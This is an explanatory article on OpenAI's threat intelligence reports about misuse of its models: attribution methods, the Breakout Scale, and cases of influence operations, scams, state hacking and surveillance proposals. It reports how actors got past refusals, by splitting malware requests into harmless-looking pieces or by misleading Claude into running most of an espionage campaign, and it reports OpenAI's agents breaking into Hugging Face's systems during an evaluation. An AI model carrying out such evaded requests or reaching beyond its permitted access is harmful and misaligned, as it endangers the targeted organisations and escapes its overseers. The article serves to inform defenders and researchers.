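# OpenAI's threat intelligence reports on malicious uses and influence operations

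## What the reports are and how they are made

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has published reports since February 2024 on people who misuse its models. Each report covers one or more groups of banned accounts and describes who seems to have run them, what they asked ChatGPT for, and how far the resulting activity spread. The people behind the accounts include hackers and propagandists with ties to governments, officials drafting plans for surveillance systems, and ordinary scammers. Computer security firms have long published similar documents, called "threat intelligence", so that other targets can recognise an attacker's methods. OpenAI gives a similar reason in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), where it says it publishes its cases to support governments, industry partners and others who are trying to prevent abuse.

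In these reports, a threat actor is a person or group that uses, or tries to use, a system to harm others, such as a state hacking unit or a scam ring. A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are, a definition from OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to be working together.

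"Disruption", the word in most of the reports' titles, means that OpenAI banned the accounts in a case and, where it chose to, shared its findings with others. The operation itself may continue. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

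### The team and what it can see

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team (I2) produces the reports. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, also briefs reporters on new editions, as he did for Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). According to speaker biographies OpenAI (2026) posted for a public talk, Nimmo co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a social network analysis company, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. His colleague Albert Zhang, who works on misuse from China, came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

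At Meta, Nimmo would have seen an influence operation's accounts, pages, posts and followers. An AI company sees the work done before anything is posted. People who run these operations use ChatGPT much as other office workers do, and they paste in their drafts, their boss's corrections and their progress reports. In a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A scam ring in Cambodia had ChatGPT compile daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. A social media platform would have been unlikely to see either kind of report.

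OpenAI's investigators also cannot track a text after it leaves ChatGPT unless it appears in public, and they do not see what the same people do with a competitor's model. Much of what they know about an operation's results comes from what the operators themselves write. The Cambodian scammers' inputs suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warned that it could not verify the figure. Operators who report to a boss also have a motive to exaggerate.

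### The editions

OpenAI has published eleven main editions, the latest on 8 October 2026.

| Edition | Matter |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | State-linked hacking groups, in a joint effort with Microsoft |
| May 2024 | Five covert influence operations |
| August 2024 | One Iranian influence operation that touched on the US presidential election |
| October 2024 | Round-up of influence and hacking cases |
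| February 2025 | Round-up, including a surveillance project and anti-American propaganda, both apparently from China |
| June 2025 | Ten cases, among them hacking, influence operations, a job scam and deceptive employment schemes |
| October 2025 | Three hacking cases, scams, Chinese surveillance proposals, two influence operations |
| February 2026 | Two scams, one apparent attempt to recruit US officials, four influence operations |
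| June 2026 | Two clusters from China posting about US technology policy |
| August 2026 | One Russian operation built around a supposed institute in Israel |
| October 2026 | One Russian and one Iranian operation, both using false fronts |

(A false front is a fake or secretly controlled organisation or journalist that gives material a respectable source.)

OpenAI's latest published total, from the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, is over 40 networks since February 2024. The four 2026 editions add twelve case studies by simple count.

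The format changed during 2026. Apart from the August 2024 report on Iran, the editions up to February 2026 each gathered several cases, and from October 2024 they mixed different kinds of abuse. The three editions since then each cover one or two cases in more detail, and all three are about influence operations. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and the mix in any edition reflects that choice as well as what its investigators found, so the absence of hacking and scams from these three does not show that they declined. The company has also republished single case studies from older round-ups as separate web pages, including OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), so the series can look longer than it is.

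### The parts of a case study

A standard case study has four headings: actor, behaviour, completions and impact. A case from February 2026 that OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook" shows what goes under each.

"Actor" covers who investigators think was using the accounts. In this case, they were a small set of users, likely in China, who wrote as employees of a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. "Behaviour" covers how they worked, on ChatGPT and elsewhere. These users drafted emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, looked up where federal offices were, and asked how to install face-swapping software.

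The "completions" part of a case study describes what the users asked the model to produce. A completion is the text a model returns in response to a prompt. The Nimbus Hub users wanted every email to present the firm as legitimate, flatter the recipient's public-sector background, offer bonuses, stay vague about the actual work, and move the conversation quickly to a video call. Under "impact", OpenAI reported no evidence that anybody had replied and said it could not tell whether the users had sent the emails.

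The more recent single-case reports follow a looser structure. The middle headings in the August 2026 report are "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which suits an operation that did most of its work without ChatGPT.

Few of the requests in these cases look malicious on their own. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as requests to translate text, modify code or create a website, that could come from a criminal or from anyone else. Its investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. This is sensible, but it means the judgement that a user is a threat actor rests on context, most of which readers never see.

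### Attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, and language is often the first clue. The Nimbus Hub users claimed to be in Hong Kong, where people typically write Traditional Chinese characters, but they wrote their prompts in the Simplified characters used on the mainland. The Russian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian, but an article on the website they were promoting mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the article was probably a machine translation of a Slavic original.

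OpenAI also looks at when accounts are active. The Nimbus Hub accounts were busiest during the mainland Chinese business day. The reports routinely note that users connected through a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China, Russia or North Korea. VPN use alone is weak evidence, since an ordinary user in those countries would need one too.

OpenAI also uses matches with public posts to determine whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a particular operation. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Other companies' findings can also link an account to an operation. In one hacking case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address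 that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails meant to steal passwords or install malicious software. Some users disclose what they do, as when a scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his or her occupation as "scammer".

OpenAI grades its conclusions with words such as "likely" and "very likely". US intelligence agencies assign these terms fixed probability ranges of 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". OpenAI's case studies give no such ranges, so readers can tell which of two judgements is firmer but not what probability OpenAI gives either one.

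"Likely originated in Russia" means that the users were probably in Russia, but it doesn't identify who paid them. An operation is state-linked when evidence connects it to a government, but the people involved may be government staff, a contractor, or sympathisers whose activity merely lines up with official policy.

OpenAI does not always attribute an operation, even when the evidence points to a particular actor. In October 2025 it described a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and were active at hours that fit North Korea. Their activity overlapped with a hacking campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had documented. OpenAI wrote that this was consistent with North Korean hackers, but that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk,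 2026) reports that a year later the company saw signs of a link between the Russian operation in Latin America and a successor to the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence business, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific threat actor.

### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, the impact part usually ends with a rating on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo devised it in 2020, when he was still at Graphika and years before he joined OpenAI, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it. He was trying to solve a practical problem. Outside researchers seldom know what an operation is meant to achieve, so they cannot say whether it succeeded. They can, however, observe where its material travels, and they can do so from the moment it appears. The six categories, as defined in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, are:

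1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile individuals, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

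A "community" here is a group of people who already share an interest or outlook. An operation whose fake accounts only talk to one another would be in Category 1, however many posts they write.

The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) states that analysts can use it without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people an operation targets. It also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The rating depends more on the kind of place the material reached than on how many people saw it there. One article on a little-read news site can lift an operation into Category 4, while a post with a million views inside one community on one platform stays in Category 1. A call for violence qualifies an operation for Category 6 even if nobody acts on it.

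The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that try to go viral, but finds it limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. For instance, an effort to win over a handful of officials in private could succeed completely and still rate low on the scale.

### Operation "No Bell"

One example is a Russian operation aimed at Africa, which OpenAI described in February 2026. A lead from Meta took OpenAI's investigators to a single ChatGPT account, likely in Russia, whose user was writing social media posts and long commentary articles about politics in sub-Saharan Africa. The user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions that they attributed to their manager, including edits and detailed feedback on particular articles.

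The articles typically praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some took up local grievances, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. The name comes from an article arguing that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user told ChatGPT was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

Next the investigators looked for the output in public and found some of it on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Facebook shows the locations of a Page's managers, and for a few of these Pages they included Russia and Ukraine. A Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Meta banned the Pages.

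The long articles appeared on African news websites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen and worked at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". An earlier online report had concluded that he did not exist. OpenAI's investigators searched Norway's national research database and the Bergen university library and found no trace of him. A photograph that accompanied his name also appeared on the profile of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian site for lawyers, apparently from the 2010s. Apart from his byline on 53 articles, the investigators found no credible evidence that he existed.

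Investigators also found that the user had tried to hide the use of AI by asking ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI text. They found one of the articles on a Ghanaian news site with its dashes removed, which had garbled a sentence.

One of the operation's Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. The operation would have rated poorly on social media alone, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because news websites had published its articles.

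There is strong evidence that Godsin is an invention, and readers can repeat most of the searches themselves. The evidence on scale is weaker. Fifty-three articles were found under his name, but OpenAI did not show that ChatGPT wrote all of them, and it gave no readership figures. It also did not identify the manager or the employer.

Gaps like these give rise to three disputes about the series as a whole. The first is whether AI gives threat actors abilities they would otherwise lack or mostly lets them do familiar work faster. The second is whether the influence operations OpenAI finds affect what people believe or how they vote. The third is how far outsiders can trust a company to report on the misuse of its own product when it alone holds most of the evidence.

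## Whether AI gives attackers new abilities or only more speed

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it kept seeing hackers and fraudsters "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining any novel offensive capability from its models. The case for this view is fairly strong. Across very different kinds of abuse, OpenAI's investigators found people using ChatGPT for work they were already doing, such as writing phishing emails, fixing code and translating messages to victims. They found no new tactics in the report's hacking cases, and the models consistently refused openly malicious requests.

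The answer depends largely on what counts as new. In one of those cases OpenAI said its models had given the hackers nothing they "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". By that standard a technique is old if anyone could have found it in public, even if this attacker lacked the skill or time to use it. But a criminal who cannot program and gets working code from a chatbot has gained an ability, even though the code contains nothing new. OpenAI and its critics can therefore agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about what AI added.

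### State-linked hackers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the joint effort with Microsoft that began the series, covered five hacking groups.

| Group | Country | Use of OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, help with code, text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translation of technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies, help with code, research on how software can stay hidden |
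| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Code for apps and websites, text probably meant for phishing, research on how malware escapes detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of defence experts and organisations in the Asia-Pacific, explanations of known software flaws, simple scripts, possible phishing text |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging, help with scripts |

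These groups made mostly routine requests, though they were serious attackers. Salmon Typhoon, for example, has historically targeted US defence contractors and government agencies, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. Its earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts had similar results.

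Experienced state hackers probably had the least to gain from GPT-4, so their requests are weak evidence of what it could do for a beginner.

The October 2024 round-up included CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacks on industrial control systems, and OpenAI again found that its models gave only limited, incremental help. OpenAI described more of the technical work in its three hacking cases from October 2025. In one, a Russian speaker with apparent ties to criminal groups used several accounts to develop software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the direct requests. The user then asked for pieces of code that had legitimate uses and, OpenAI thinks, probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, though others were for automating chores such as job applications.

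The users who wrote in Korean used each account for one kind of technical task. OpenAI declined to attribute them to North Korea, and it found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign Trellix documented.

The third case concerned Chinese-speaking hackers whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They had ChatGPT write polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers in Chinese, English and Japanese, and asked it for help with their malware. OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated. For example, they polished the tone of an email but left implausible contact details in the signature. In OpenAI's view, ChatGPT helped them make fewer language mistakes, write routine code faster and fix failures more quickly.

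Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) pointed out that defenders and targets have long relied on poor grammar and awkward phrasing to spot phishing. If a model removes those signs, targets lose one of their main defences, even if the attacker saves only a little effort.

### Job applicants and surveillance proposals

In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts connected with several suspected deceptive employment campaigns. The campaigns resembled schemes in which North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Such schemes existed before chatbots, but a model presumably makes it easier for one person to maintain several fake applicants at once, which would be the kind of gain in scale OpenAI describes.

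Surveillance is harder to judge. The "Peer Review" case of February 2025 involved users, apparently in China, who were designing a tool to monitor social media with AI and claimed that it was for Chinese security forces. Eight months later OpenAI described another user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". It would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A different user, probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were travelling. (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in western China.)

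The users in these two projects had ChatGPT do paperwork and did not ask it to do any monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that a government had used either tool. Some other users did try to investigate individuals, asking who funded an X account critical of Beijing or who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information that did not answer the question. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a user asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". The model produced about 500 words on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

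These cases are good evidence of what some Chinese officials and contractors want to build, but they don't show much about what AI adds to surveillance, because the monitoring itself would run on other software that OpenAI can't observe. Scale also matters a great deal in this kind of monitoring, since no police force could hire enough people to read millions of posts for political content.

### Scams

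Many scammers have little technical skill and work in languages they do not speak, so they stand to gain more from a chatbot than state hacking groups do. OpenAI divides a scam into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" stirs up a strong emotion such as greed, fear or attraction, and the "sting" extracts the money.

The Cambodian ring that set a "kill" value for each victim, which OpenAI named "Date Bait" in February 2026, targeted young men in Indonesia. For the ping, or first contact, it used ChatGPT to write ads for "Klub Romantis", a supposedly high-end dating and escort service, and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships and then sent him to Telegram.

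During the zing, human workers and automated replies kept up an increasingly romantic and sexual conversation. The scammers then steered the man to a fake dating platform with AI-generated announcements of prizes won by invented clients. A "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. For the sting, the scammers invented a final charge, such as a "verification deposit", and blocked him once he had sent as much as he could.

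Romance scams existed long before AI, and OpenAI suspects that the targeted ads did much to draw people in, but the automated receptionist was unusual. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, which must have made the business easier to run. The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could verify this no better than their supposed income. Even so, the case study opens by saying the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", which seems more confident than that evidence allows.

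Another network, also likely in Cambodia, shows more clearly how AI can save labour. It invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where an "investment expert" and several eager investors appeared to be talking. An OpenAI investigator who received an invitation found that the scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. Someone fluent in English could have written the same conversation without AI, but with AI the scammers didn't need such a person.

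In a separate case study of a network around Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI cited reports that gangs in the region recruit workers with promises of legitimate jobs and then trap them through debt and coercion.

OpenAI points out that people also use ChatGPT to check whether messages are scams. It says they do so millions of times a month, and in October 2025 it estimated that they did so up to three times as often as scammers used the model. The estimate is plausible but hard to interpret. OpenAI gave no method for it, "up to" makes it an upper limit, and the count of scams can include only activity that OpenAI recognised. More importantly, it compares the number of uses rather than their consequences. A single request from a scammer may produce a text message for thousands of phones, while checking a suspicious message usually protects one person.

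### What other companies have found

The people OpenAI bans often also use other companies' models. The Chinese-speaking hackers of October 2025 looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate mass phishing, and OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. China's "cyber special operations", the campaign that continued after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, relied on AI models that the operators ran themselves. Many of these were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so their makers cannot ban users. If attackers take their worst requests to such models, OpenAI's cases will look mild even if AI-assisted hacking becomes very dangerous.

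Hackers have used AI for a new technique in at least one clear case. In June 2025 Google found that APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was using malware against Ukraine that sent prompts to a language model while it ran. Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then wrote commands for gathering documents and information about the computer. Ordinary malware carries its commands with it, but it can steal the same documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malware programs with novel uses of AI, three of which Google had seen in real operations.

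A more serious challenge to the "faster, not new" view came in November 2025, five weeks after OpenAI restated it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out attacks as well as prepare them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and it did 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The targets, about 30 in all, included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

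The percentage measures Claude's share of the labour, and a skilled team could have attacked the same 30 organisations without Claude. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, so the human operators had to check its work. Some outside security researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic said, and complained that the company had published no technical traces for others to check. But even if the figure were lower, a few people would still have delegated most of an espionage campaign to Claude, which OpenAI's published cases do not show anyone doing with ChatGPT.

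Google's reports showed a similar change during 2026. The February edition said that neither government-backed hackers nor propagandists had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A criminal group had planned to use this one on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. Google may have prevented the attacks by finding the flaw first.

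Google had high confidence that a model (probably not its own Gemini) had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code looked like a textbook example, with long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that AI wrote the program but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google based the second conclusion mainly on the type of flaw, a faulty assumption about whom to trust, because language models are better at noticing such mistakes than conventional scanning tools are. The exploit also required a valid login.

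The same edition contains what may be the best example of scale turning into ability. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Human experts already do this kind of analysis, but Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Under OpenAI's standard, this would probably count as existing knowledge applied faster, but a defender would face a group with more working attacks than its staff could have built without AI.

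Autonomous tools strengthen this argument. CyberInsider, citing Google's findings, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scans and handled errors as they arose. Townsend (2026) states his conclusion in his title, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* interprets the same Google report more conservatively and attributes the current advantage to efficiency. Both descriptions fit the six-hour case, because the steps were familiar but a poorly staffed attacker could now carry them out that quickly.

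### OpenAI's newer models

In 2024 OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and its observations of real hackers supported the same conclusion, but its tests now support a very different one. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets the precautions each level requires. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. In August it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for an upcoming model called Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

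A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

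Somewhat weaker models had already been involved in an accident outside a test. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. No threat actor directed the attack, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

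Those safeguards now matter much more than they did for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September and confirmed the Critical rating. The company first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In tests of whether users could talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests would still have to get past separate monitoring systems and the investigators who ban accounts.

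OpenAI's 2025 finding still fits the cases it had published by then. It is no longer a reliable guide to what an attacker could gain from OpenAI's models, because the company now says its best model can discover and exploit unknown flaws. The newer reports do not establish how much attackers have actually gained, or what hackers have attempted with models rated High or Critical, because none of the four main editions in 2026 includes a case of malware development or network intrusion.

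## How much effect the influence operations have, and the test of the 2024 elections

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024, about five months before the US presidential election. The report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), described five operations that had used OpenAI's models.

| Operation | Origin | Use of OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
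| Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixed code for posting on Telegram, wrote short political comments in Russian and English |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Wrote comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG, translated and edited articles for its own websites |
| Spamouflage | China | Studied social media activity, wrote posts in several languages, fixed code for websites |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Wrote and translated long articles, headlines and tags for its website |
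| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a company in Israel | Wrote articles and comments, mainly about Gaza and to a lesser extent about India's elections, and invented people to post them |

Bad Grammar rated Category 1, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, and none of the other operations rated above Category 2. Bad Grammar's operators ran at least a dozen Telegram accounts and posed as Americans from both sides of politics, but very few of their comments received a like or a reply. They were also apparently chatting with a cryptocurrency scammer in what seem to have been private messages.

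Zero Zeno and Spamouflage both replied to their own posts, which made a thread look busy without adding any real readers. Michigan Public (2024) reported Nimmo's explanation that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem of getting material in front of people credibly.

This was a reasonable reading of five cases, but operators who publish a chatbot's refusal messages by mistake, as Bad Grammar's did, are also the easiest to catch. OpenAI warned that such operations could rate higher if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them. In *Propagandists are using AI too*, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) saw more potential in real influential accounts, which some governments secretly hire, than in fake accounts powered by AI. They also warned against exaggerating the threat, because voters who suspect trolls behind every post may lose trust in elections.

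### The 2024 elections

OpenAI announced its election rules in January 2024. It barred developers from building tools for political campaigning and lobbying, because it did not yet know how effective its models might be at personalised persuasion. It also banned chatbots that pretended to be candidates or local governments, and applications that discouraged people from voting.

OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, refused requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. It refused Doppelganger's operators when they tried to make images of European politicians. OpenAI also said it would attach signed data to its images so that others could check where they came from, although taking a screenshot removes that data. ChatGPT would refer Americans who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State.

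OpenAI enforced the rules within days, against a chatbot made for an American campaign group. A political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, had commissioned Dean.Bot from a start-up named Delphi. The bot imitated Phillips in conversations with voters and disclosed that it was AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for breaking the rules on campaigning and impersonation, the Washington Post reported. This was a much easier case than a covert operation because nobody had hidden who was behind the bot.

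In August 2024 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that Microsoft had already described. It was the first covert operation that OpenAI tied to the presidential race. The operators wrote long articles for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets, and short comments for about a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. They covered both presidential candidates, Gaza and Scottish independence, and mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, possibly to seem more authentic. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. Storm-2035 continued after the ban, and OpenAI reported on it again in June 2025.

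By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including some run by hackers. Some had written about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, but OpenAI saw none of them go viral or build a lasting audience with this material. A Russian operation called "Stop News" did reach Category 3, which OpenAI attributed largely to its apparent "information partnerships" with other organisations. When investigators looked again in August 2025, the main X account of its "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers. The brand's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

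OpenAI reported after the election that in the month before polling day, ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates, and had referred people to CanIVote.org about a million times. OpenAI also said that on election day and the day after, about two million ChatGPT answers directed users to news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters for results. These figures show that the safeguards were working at scale, but they are weak evidence about deception, because most people who asked for a picture of Trump were probably not propagandists, and OpenAI did not count the requests that got through.

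Outside researchers also found little sign that AI had decided the 2024 elections. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election. They cautioned that data on how such material affects voters is scarce, and thought the material had inflamed debate and reinforced false claims already circulating. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI from elections that year. About half were not meant to deceive, and in most of the deceptive cases, people could have made the content cheaply without AI.

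OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning in the usage policies it introduced in October 2025, a year before the US midterms. The policies also prohibit lobbying, election interference and attempts to keep people from voting. OpenAI had already relaxed its rule on images by letting the image generator it released in March 2025 depict adult public figures unless they opted out.

### One prompt, six audiences

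The best evidence that distribution matters more than AI-generated text comes from "Fish Food", an operation OpenAI described in February 2026. It was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. None of the accounts had a declared connection to Rybar.

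The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model had written both tweets in one batch, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

This is close to a natural experiment, but a very small one. The tweets had different wording, and follower numbers don't explain the whole gap in views, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but its tweet drew over 2,600 times as many views. Still, better writing probably couldn't have made up for an audience of 827.

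OpenAI put "Fish Food" at the top of Category 3 because it saw no mainstream media pick up the material. The same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans.

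### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that had more effect by using organisations and journalists that did not look like propaganda sources. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", was the first operation that OpenAI had rated Category 5.

Its front was the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that a fake manager called Mia Clark hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. Antoniuk reports that the staff apparently worked in good faith and did not know that Russians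 were running it. OpenAI inferred who was in charge from the operators' reports, which discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for forged audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one clip that purported to show the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued an official denial.

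Johnson takes such denials as a sign that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore. That may be so, but a government facing protests has good reason to deny a rumour about the water supply even when few people have heard it.

The Category 5 rating depended on a different episode. The operators claimed that they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet did report one such event at a school. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

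A few fake emails led to a real event, press coverage on two continents and a politician's statement. This is an impressive result, but one politician's reaction is weak evidence of wide influence, and a far-right Polish politician was presumably already inclined to attack admirers of Bandera. One could also argue for Category 6, which covers concrete action, because a school apparently did what the emails asked. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' own claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", since they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

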